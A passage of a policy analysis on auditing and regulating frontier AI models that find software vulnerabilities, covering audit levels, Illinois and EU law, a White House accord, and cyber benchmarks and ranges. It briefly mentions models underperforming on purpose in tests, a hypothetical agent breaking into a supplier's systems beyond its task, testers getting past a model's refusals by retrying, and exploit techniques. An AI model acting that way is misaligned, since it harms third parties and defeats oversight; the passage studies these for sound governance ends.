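| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's inner workings; removal of all safeguards; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
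| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; any document, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspections of hardware and buildings at short notice; tamper-evident logs; several separate audit teams | Entirely new ways of cheating |

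The paper says the cost figures are loose guesses. It recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 it judged level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Level 1 audits already exist. One of the first was METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

Level 1 is a weak basis for trusting a model with hacking ability, because it can miss the abilities that a patient, expert attacker would draw out. The paper's example of a conclusion at this level is that, in three weeks of testing, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That might reassure a hospital, even though patient, expert attackers are the ones it has most reason to fear.

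### A moderate-level audit of a vulnerability-discovery system

Level 2 is more useful and, according to the paper, would probably be feasible by mid-2026. An auditor could use it to examine a developer, such as Anthropic, that has both a restricted hacking model and a filtered public version.

| Object of audit | What the auditor would see | What the auditor could conclude | What would remain uncertain |
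|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Both versions without safeguards; samples of the company's own cyber tests | Whether sampled results hold up when someone else repeats the tests, and whether the model seems to underperform on purpose | What attackers could achieve with a better harness or more money |
| Safeguards and access | The filters, separately and together; records of admitted users | Whether the filters withstand a skilled team, and whether sampled users met the company's criteria | Future jailbreaks; users outside the sample |
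| Containment | Network settings and logs from sampled runs; reports of past incidents | Whether those runs could have reached outside networks, and whether staff followed procedure when something went wrong | Runs that nobody disclosed |
| Handling of flaws | Dated records for a sample of findings; a list of who can see unrepaired flaws | Whether the company reported the flaws when it had promised to | Findings that the company never recorded |

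The paper's risk categories don't include flaws that a model finds in other companies' software, so the parties would have to write the last row into the contract.

Such an audit could settle several disputes that outsiders currently cannot, such as whether Anthropic's count of serious vulnerabilities holds up under expert review and whether the company followed its own rules before releasing a model. But it could not determine whether the release was wise unless someone had first decided how much hacking ability the public should have and with what safeguards.

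It would also struggle to keep up with new versions of the model. At level 2, auditors check that the model they tested is the one that customers use, which would at least reveal a change. But the paper says there is no consensus on when a change is big enough to require a new audit. For hacking, the answer may depend on the harness as much as the model.

The auditor would also have to protect the working exploits and successful jailbreaks it handled. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or in closed computing environments, which should also stop the developer from watching the tests and training its next model to pass them. Anthropic and Britain's AISI have tested software for such two-way secrecy, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

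### Independence and payment

The paper borrows most of its independence rules from financial auditing. A lead auditor may not own shares in the company it audits, and other team members must disclose any they own. Firms must keep auditing apart from consulting so that they don't audit their own advice. People who move between a developer and an auditor should wait for a cooling-off period. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result of the audit.

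Some of these rules will be difficult to follow in such a small field. Many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them, and cannot sell quickly if the company is private. Auditors in other industries often have to limit any one client to 10% or 15% of their fees, but there are so few frontier developers that an auditor that specializes in AI might easily exceed that. Brundage and colleagues think a higher limit may be necessary. They would also let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical jobs on an audit led by someone else.

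A fixed fee doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because an auditor that displeases a client may lose the next contract and, with it, access to the next model. The paper therefore lists other ways of paying:

- Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, some have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and an insurer may care little about victims whose losses it doesn't cover.
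- A regulator could collect money into a fund and pay the auditors from it. This would weaken the developer's influence but strengthen the government's.
- Large business customers could pay, especially in sectors such as health and finance. They want accurate results, but each may wait for another to bear the cost.
- The whole industry could pay a levy to an industry body or an independent organisation. A body that the developers controlled would bring the original problem back.

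The paper also allows for mixtures of these, but recommends none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work. It calls for progress on this question by the end of 2026. One fairly simple rule to copy would be to have a regulator choose the auditor and the developer pay, as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can do with expert reviews of financial firms.

### State laws

Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of AI developers. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to hire the auditor themselves (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). It applies to companies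 with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

The auditor must be an independent third party. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that lawmakers amended the bill to clarify the auditor's qualifications, the audit's contents and the protection of company secrets. The changes were partly a response to concerns from Anthropic, which will presumably have to be audited. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill, which passed the House 110 to 0.

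The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own published safety framework. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its protection of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company could get around human oversight. An audit could therefore touch on capability, safeguards and containment, but Hunton's list doesn't include how a developer handles the flaws its model finds in other people's software.

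Each company writes its own framework, so the Illinois audit is only as demanding as the company chooses to make it. The framework also concerns "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of major damage to property. Cyber attacks can qualify, but a developer could comply fully without showing how it prevents ordinary hacking. Civil penalties can reach $3 million per violation, a small sum for companies this large.

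Developers must publish a redacted summary of the audit, but lawyers' accounts differ on whether the state receives the full report. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the full report goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Hunton's wording suggests that they receive the redacted summary. With only that version, the attorney general could not easily tell whether the missing parts described a failure.

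Accounts of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also conflict. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says neither the RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 requires independent audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under the law. Cooley's reading is probably safer because it compares the Illinois, California and New York laws in detail. On either account, New York does not require annual audits.

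Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes California's new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, as creating a process for validating AI auditors. That process could also help Illinois, because a developer looking for an auditor in 2028 might prefer one that California had already approved. But approving auditors doesn't oblige anyone to hire them. The law firm also says that the FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, includes independent evaluation of developers.

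### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments at length. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, and ensure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work. The company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent committee of its board will receive reports from everyone involved.

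The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that some of the accord's measures were already company practice or policy. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the year's hacking incidents.

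The accord's wording leaves the companies a lot of room. It accepts an auditor "or evaluator", which might let a company have someone measure its model without judging the result against any standard. The outsider has to assess whether the controls work "as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so a weak filter can pass. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to agree on standards at regular meetings, which Crowell & Moring think could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between developers to slow down AI.

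On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of these steps after officials met the companies. The companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and will announce by then how they plan to introduce controls to stop models from entering systems unexpectedly (CNA, 2026). They committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committees meet by then.

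These dates are better than an undated promise. But the auditors could be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to apply, and six large companies have four weeks to find qualified firms, which favours auditors who already work for them. The commitment on board committees is weaker than the rest, although those committees are meant to make sure somebody acts on bad findings.

### Evaluators inside the companies

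Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September, when they promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in August could have followed the few days of tests that led the company to restrict work on Astra, instead of reading about them afterwards. Such access would remove one of the main advantages developers have over outside auditors, which is seeing a model while it is still in training.

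The arrangement partly resembles the paper's level 3, at which auditors review training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. But level 3 auditors also have the authority to examine any part of the company, must be paid by someone other than the developer, and send their unredacted reports to an oversight body. An evaluator without those rights might see a great deal and be unable to tell anyone. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to share their assumptions. American law partly addresses this problem in financial auditing by requiring the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years.

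### Who is qualified

The accord doesn't define a qualified auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls, agrees to examine only some of them and then issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter requirements would probably bring it business. Her point about scope is still sound, because a favourable report on a developer's filters that left out its test networks would be of little use to a company that one of the developer's models had broken into.

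She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work starts, defined criteria and independent checks on audit quality. Accreditation would help because another body would verify an auditor's competence and impartiality. As a sign of progress, she cites a joint service from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the AI Underwriting Company. It combines a standard examination of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Both organisations have an interest in the success of such schemes. A certificate for ordinary business agents also doesn't show that the auditor could assess a model like Mythos. CREST's accreditation of penetration testers is more relevant, but it too covers only the firm.

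TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, raised a related objection in Illinois. Its representative said the law would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certificates. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work.

His answer is only partly convincing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that test frontier AI for safety employ only a few hundred people full-time. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. The accounting firms have plenty of staff who can check records and access lists, but presumably few who could judge whether a model had found a new way into a hardened system. Penetration testers can supply some of that skill. To combine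 these abilities, Brundage and colleagues propose that one lead auditor take responsibility for the work of specialist subcontractors. They also suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

Accreditation could make the shortage worse at first if it excluded capable people who lacked the right certificate. To address this, the paper proposes tiered accreditation, with a basic qualification and further ones in subjects such as cybersecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work.

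### Checking the auditors

Financial auditing is the usual model for private auditors under public rules, and its record is mixed. It shows that outsiders can examine a company's most sensitive information year after year without leaking it. But Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved false accounts for years. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of the risk when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could easily come to depend on a few large clients too.

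After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that sets rules for auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. The paper proposes a similar body for AI. It would accredit auditors, fine or exclude those that broke the rules, and sometimes have a second firm repeat an audit to check whether the two reached the same conclusion. The government would have final approval of the body's standards, but the body could pay higher salaries than the government does. To limit capture, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and audit industries, and several governments could share the power to appoint them.

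Such a board would not fix every problem. Conflicts of interest have persisted in financial auditing despite the reforms, and the public still tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, though auditors don't claim this. The same misunderstanding is likely with AI, and could do more harm. A hospital that believed an audit had proved a model safe might put off replacing vulnerable software.

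Auditors may also need protection. Finding ways around a model's filters can break the developer's terms of use, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might sue a small firm that publishes unfavourable results. The paper recommends a legal "safe harbour" for those who test in good faith and follow agreed practices. It warns against making this too broad, because if neither the auditor nor the developer were liable, victims would have nobody to sue. Developers could offer some of the same protection now by promising in their contracts not to retaliate.

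A board would also need criteria for the auditors to apply. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require companies to have a policy. A standing board like the one *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* proposes could write the missing standards. For systems that find vulnerabilities, it could start with containment and the handling of flaws. For example, it could soon require that no test system can reach the open internet without a named person's approval. An auditor could check this from network settings and logs. A limit on hacking ability would take longer to write, because the board would first have to agree on how to measure that ability.

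## The case for regulating software and its users instead of auditing models

Critics of model audits think the law should concentrate on the companies that make software and the people who use it, rather than on AI developers. Most audit proposals cover only a handful of developers with leading models, and even a skilled and independent auditor can't examine companies outside the rules. The critics expect similar hacking ability to spread to cheaper models that anyone can download, which an audit of Anthropic or OpenAI would do nothing about. The flaws these models find are in other companies' software, and they do harm only when somebody exploits them. Any attacker can exploit a flaw until someone repairs it, and the repair works against every attacker, whichever model they have.

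### Who makes the argument

Few people defend all of this, but several parts of it came up at a House of Representatives subcommittee hearing on 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Joyce (2026), who runs Google's threat intelligence group, said in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* that attackers don't need a breakthrough model. Some had built harnesses around less advanced models and used those to look for vulnerabilities. Her group had also discovered criminals using an AI model to help find and exploit a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. Google helped the maker fix it before the criminals could carry out the mass attack they had planned. This was the only confirmed case Google had seen by then, though Joyce expected there were others. She didn't argue against audits, but her evidence suggests that auditing only the most advanced models would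 miss some dangerous ones.

Jack Cable runs Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, and earlier helped build the US government's "Secure by Design" initiative. In his written testimony, Cable calls it "generally futile" to try to restrict what models can do, because open-weight models will spread anyway. He would prefer to prevent whole classes of software flaws. He points out that even Mythos finds familiar kinds, such as the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold. Programmers have known about that mistake since 1972, and "memory-safe" programming languages prevent it automatically. Cable says AI can now help rewrite old code in weeks for thousands of dollars, work that used to take years and cost millions.

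AI-written code also adds to the problem. Cable cites an academic benchmark in which about a third of the code from the best models had security or correctness problems. He wants Congress to start by requiring federal agencies and their contractors to use safeguards against whole classes of flaws whenever AI writes their code. Corridor would profit from such a rule. Still, a rule about how companies write software would do some good even if no attacker ever used AI.

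In his written testimony, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes requiring government permission to release an AI model and asks Congress to limit what government agencies do with AI. At the hearing he said that "the question is not how do we rein in AI", according to Legis1, which covers Congress. He also wants agencies to disclose the software flaws they find instead of keeping them for espionage. Chinese hackers obtained an NSA exploit known as EpMe and used it for years. He argues that as AI makes flaws cheaper to find, two parties will more often find the same one independently, so a secret flaw will lose its value sooner.

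The subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, saw testing and secure software as compatible. In the transcript *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), he supports both Trump's order and building security in from the first line of code.

### What small models found in FreeBSD

The claim that hacking ability spreads quickly is partly technical, and security researchers have tested it. Fort reports the best-known experiment in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, published within two days of the Mythos announcement. He founded AISLE, which builds AI systems for finding flaws, so he has a commercial reason to argue that Mythos is not unique.

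Fort chose the FreeBSD flaw that Nicholas Carlini had reported in March and that Anthropic had presented as a leading example of what Mythos could do. The faulty function copies login data from a network packet into a space with 96 bytes left without checking the data's length, so an attacker can send more than fits and overwrite adjacent memory.

He gave eight models this one function, told them it handled data from the network, and asked them to assess its security. The models had no tools. All eight found the flaw, including an open model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). At least one of the eight, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is closed, though some accounts describe them all as open.

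A reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the function. Fort then ran the comparison on more models. Of the six that he tested three times on the repaired code, only one recognised it as safe every time, and three called it vulnerable every time. Those three reported a vulnerability in both versions, so their success on the original function is weak evidence that they can tell vulnerable code from safe code.

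Fort had also already chosen where the models should look, which was the hardest choice. The FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files. If a model raised one false alarm for every hundred files, a scan of the whole kernel would produce 350 false alarms, and someone would have to pick out the real flaw. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper limit on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, but he argues that a good harness can select the relevant passages itself.

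In *System Over Model*, Fort tested that argument with a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model and then has the model check its own findings. He reports that six models, given the whole 1,653-line file, each found the FreeBSD flaw in at least one of three runs. He then scanned the entire kernel in ten hours with GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic checks. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of AI coding assistants, and several were real bugs. One was a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity FreeBSD was still assessing. The weekend's work cost less than $100 in model fees. Fort concludes that hiding the tools that find software's flaws doesn't make the software safer.

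Another researcher, clearbluejar, got weaker results with two open models. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about fifty files from the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw, and neither model reported it. Repeated runs on the faulty file went much better, and one model found the flaw 17 times out of 17. False alarms were the bigger problem. That model's first scan had produced 30 supposedly valid findings, but only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the one clearbluejar was looking for. Adding a step that required the model to show that an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 findings to five.

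Stronger public models have produced contradictory results. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a test in which five models, some open and some closed, received the full file and a short instruction to find the vulnerability. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, none of them found the FreeBSD flaw or a subtler one in OpenBSD, a related operating system. Yet Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that two of the same models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, found the FreeBSD flaw. The prompts and harnesses probably account for much of the difference, which supports Fort's view that the system around a model matters as much as the model.

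None of this required a working attack. To exploit the FreeBSD flaw, Mythos had to deliver more than 1,000 bytes of instructions through an overflow with room for about 304, and it did so by splitting them across 15 network requests. When Fort gave the smaller models the same problem, none thought of that solution, though several suggested others that he did not test. Semgrep's *Mythos* also identifies exploits rather than detection as the model's biggest advance. So there is good evidence that cheap models can help find flaws, but much less that they can turn those flaws into attacks.

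### How far open models trail

Britain's AISI measured the gap differently, by matching open-weight models with closed ones that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

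The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, cost $1.19, though it didn't get as far. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by trying again.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. But the closed models in the comparison came out before April 2026, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps in ability it had ever seen, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

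If the same gap had applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have appeared between August and November. The first evidence suggested it might take longer. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it better than any earlier open-weight model. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading American models at building exploits for the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, so when an open model catches up, there may be nothing to limit its use.

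### What product law already requires

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the software itself. Its Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, manufacturers' main duties are to assess security risks from design through to maintenance, keep known exploitable vulnerabilities out of their products, and fix newly found ones without delay through security updates.

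Most of these duties are due to apply from December 2027, but the reporting deadlines have been in force since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

The deadlines apply only to flaws that are being exploited, so if an AI system finds a thousand flaws in a product and nobody is exploiting them, the manufacturer has nothing to report. This spares the authorities many minor notices, but they may not learn how large a company's repair backlog is. The rule against known vulnerabilities has a different weakness, since a manufacturer that doesn't look for flaws will know about fewer of them. The duty to assess risks should limit this, especially if regulators come to expect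 companies to scan their own code with AI, as the law firm thinks they may.

Whether the Act covers a vulnerability-discovery tool depends on how it is supplied. A scanner that a company sells for customers to install is covered as a product with digital elements. A model that customers can reach only as an online service, such as Mythos, probably falls outside the Act on its own, but it might be covered as the remote part of an installed product from the same company. Free tools that nobody supplies as part of a business are generally exempt. Even where the Act applies, it deals only with the tool's own security against attackers, so a scanner could meet every requirement and still be highly effective at attacking other systems, such as those of hospitals.

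Other laws apply to the organisations that run software. Under an EU directive called NIS2, the directors of essential businesses such as energy companies can be personally liable for failures to manage cyber risk. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has long treated a lack of "reasonable" security as an unfair practice, and in California consumers can sue. The law firm suggests that AI may raise the standard of what is reasonable. This would let the law keep up with attackers without anyone having to define a dangerous model, but a company may discover that it fell short only after a breach. (Computer-misuse law already covers people who break in deliberately, though it is little deterrent to a foreign intelligence service.)

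### The options in the GAO assessment

The GAO assessment from November 2026 groups its sixteen policy options under four goals. GAO offers the options for legislators, agencies, standards bodies and industry to consider, not as recommendations.

| Goal | Options |
|---|---|
| Fill gaps in cybersecurity guidance and practice | Harmonise requirements; share more information on threats; close gaps in handling AI-related privacy risks; apply basic security practices better |
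| Fill gaps in research | Study how to adopt AI safely for cybersecurity; develop ways to manage the identities of AI agents; expand testing environments |
| Govern AI security tools throughout their use | Keep a predictable, rule-based fallback for critical functions; require human approval for consequential actions; buy AI products according to risk; validate tools' output before and during use; check that tools are worth having; appoint a senior official for privacy risks; restrict autonomous AI in consequential functions until it is certified |
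| Strengthen the workforce | Maintain current cybersecurity skills; build expertise in AI |

Most of these options concern organisations that buy or use AI for security. GAO doesn't list compulsory testing of frontier models before release or liability for software makers. The option closest to the critics' position is better basic security practice, and one of GAO's examples supports it. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services and stolen passwords to get into devices that had weak passwords and no two-factor authentication. Ordinary precautions by the devices' owners would have made the attack much harder, whichever AI services the attacker had used.

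But several of the options still depend on testing AI systems. A hospital validating an AI security tool would lack accepted criteria, just as an auditor of the underlying model would, and would probably have less expertise to make up for it.

### Software that nobody maintains

A duty to repair software does little good if nobody is left to carry it out. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must generally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, but a hospital may keep a machine for fifteen. The duties on design and repair mostly don't apply to products on the market before December 2027, unless the manufacturer substantially changes the product. Volunteers who publish free software are largely exempt, which is reasonable because many would stop publishing if they faced fines.

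Guariglia accepts that some systems may be impossible to patch and wants the government to retire software that nobody maintains. Until then, owners can disconnect old machines from the internet. Joyce points out that a flaw poses less immediate risk if attackers cannot reach it. Cable wants Congress to spend several billion dollars on a non-profit that would rewrite and maintain important open-source components and find new maintainers for abandoned projects.

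These are sensible measures, but they would take years and need a lot of public money. In the meantime, restricting the most capable models is one of the few protections for old systems that don't require their owners to act.

### The months before open models catch up

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. Cable's objection that restrictions are futile is strong against a permanent ban, but weaker against a delay of several months. The value of such a delay depends on how quickly repairs reach users. The small repair to curl took 49 days to publish and longer to reach some Debian users. Even seven months is therefore short for a power company with old equipment, but long enough for a browser maker to fix a great deal.

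The delay also depends on how well the leading developers guard against distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told the subcommittee that rivals could use distillation to copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. The forum's members have an interest in stopping rivals from copying their models, but the argument is plausible. If Meserole is right, an audit of who can use Mythos, and of how Anthropic detects mass copying, would also affect how soon open models catch up.

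Defenders also need to know how much time they have. AISI could estimate the gap only because it had tested the leading closed models as well as the open ones.

### Agents that go beyond what their user asked

Rules for users work best when the user meant to do harm or was careless. Suppose a bank tells an AI agent to look for flaws in the bank's own test network, and the agent finds a connection to a supplier and breaks into the supplier's systems too. The bank didn't ask for this, and the supplier's software may have been reasonably secure. The break-in may be partly due to how the developer trained the model, which the bank can't inspect or change.

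The bank could still have prevented the break-in by closing the connection. Meserole distinguishes the model and its harness, which can fail in ways that are hard to predict, from the computing environment and tools, where engineers can set firm limits. A law could require such limits from anyone who runs an agent capable of attacking networks. It would apply to a developer testing its own model and to a security firm using an open one, so it would cover more organizations than audits of a few leading developers. GAO's option of requiring human approval for consequential actions fits this approach.

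However, people who run agents need to know how strict those limits have to be. An agent that rarely strays from its instructions and can't get past a simple barrier needs less supervision than one that looks for a way out. The bank could learn something about this from its own trials, but the developer or an outside tester with deeper access to the model could learn much more.

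## Whether cyber capability can be measured well enough to set thresholds

OpenAI's Critical level, the NSA's classified benchmark and the limits a careful bank might set for its own agents all require a way to measure how good a model is at breaking into systems. Testers can already show convincingly that a model has done something difficult under particular conditions. A threshold requires more, because a company or regulator has to decide whether the model has crossed it. That decision shouldn't depend on the tester's luck, budget or choice of tasks, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that it often would.

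### What the main kinds of test measure

The simplest tests use flaws that people have already found and repaired. CyberGym, a public benchmark, has 1,507 tasks based on such flaws in real open-source programs. The model gets a general description of a flaw and has to reproduce it. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model succeeded on 83% of the tasks with one attempt at each, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. With so many tasks, luck has little effect on the score. But the testers tell the model what to look for, and since the flaws are public, some of the answers may have been in its training data.

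Exploit-writing tasks test what a model can do with a known flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a benchmark built by two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. The model gets one of 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, together with the patch. Software then checks for 16 abilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker wants. Mythos Preview reached that level with 21 of the 41 flaws. This is good evidence of how much the model would help a criminal who studies a new security update and attacks people who haven't installed it, but the tasks don't test whether the model could have found the flaws itself.

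Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine many steps. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a private company that tests AI models, reports that a model often does well on separate tasks but fails when it has to arrange them in order or recover from its own mistakes. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, the model solved 20 of 22 separate challenges at least once but averaged 59% on multi-stage scenarios. The gap is partly due to the scoring, since "at least once" rewards repeated attempts. Most ranges have no defenders, so they are better at showing whether a model can plan an attack than whether it could carry one out undetected.

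The fourth approach is to let the model search live software for unknown flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic turned to this partly because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. However, nobody knows how many flaws remain in a program, so a tester can count the flaws the model finds but not the ones it misses. The test is also hard to repeat because earlier searches have already removed some of the flaws, as happened at curl.

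The need to check findings creates a further bias, toward flaws that are easy to confirm. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because an automatic tool can confirm them. A mistake in a program's logic, like curl's encryption flaw, usually needs a person to judge it. Mozilla notes that false reports are easy to generate but take maintainers a lot of work to deal with, so a count of findings means little without a count of the false ones.

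Irregular's FrontierCyber suite is designed to be realistic while giving the model a definite goal, and it uses real software and hardware without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top "elite" category. Astra was clearly better, but both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Either chance played a large part or human ratings of difficulty don't match what models find difficult. Both explanations are a problem for anyone who wants to set a threshold at "hard".

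### AISI's 32-step range

The best-known range is AISI's The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network with four subnetworks and about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network but must explore it, steal passwords, move between computers and take data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scoring, which groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. The model works in a simple loop with standard hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens.

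AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next-best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment, in 3 of 10.

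OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones range in 2 of 10 attempts in its first evaluation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's May post gives the result as 3 of 10 and does not explain the change. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the range, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder.

In December, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy. The table gives the main results from all three ranges, with exact 95% confidence intervals. Each interval contains, roughly, the underlying success rates compatible with the result, assuming the runs are independent.

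| Model | Range | Completed runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, version reported in April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, version reported in May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, version reported in May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5, as reported in May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
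| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

### What ten runs can establish

The two versions of Mythos Preview had success rates of 30% and 60% on The Last Ones, but their intervals overlap from 26% to 65%. If both versions had the same true success rate, chance could still produce a gap at least this wide in about a quarter of comparisons. The newer version was probably better, because it also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not, but the ten runs on The Last Ones cannot firmly establish that on their own.

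Suppose a regulator restricted any model that completed the range in at least five of ten runs. This rule would have restricted the May version but not the April version. A model with an underlying success rate of 40% would be restricted in about 37% of such tests, and one with a rate of 60% would be left unrestricted in about 17%. A developer whose model narrowly reached the threshold could reasonably ask for another test, and after enough tests it would probably get a result below the threshold.

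More runs would help and are fairly cheap. A tester would need 40 to 50 runs of each model to have a good chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one. At the median costs AISI reported for the two Astra models on Zero Energy, 50 runs would cost about $8,000 to $21,000, a small expense for a decision about a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Partial scores also help, because a model that regularly reaches step 30 of 32 is much closer to success than one that stops at step 5.

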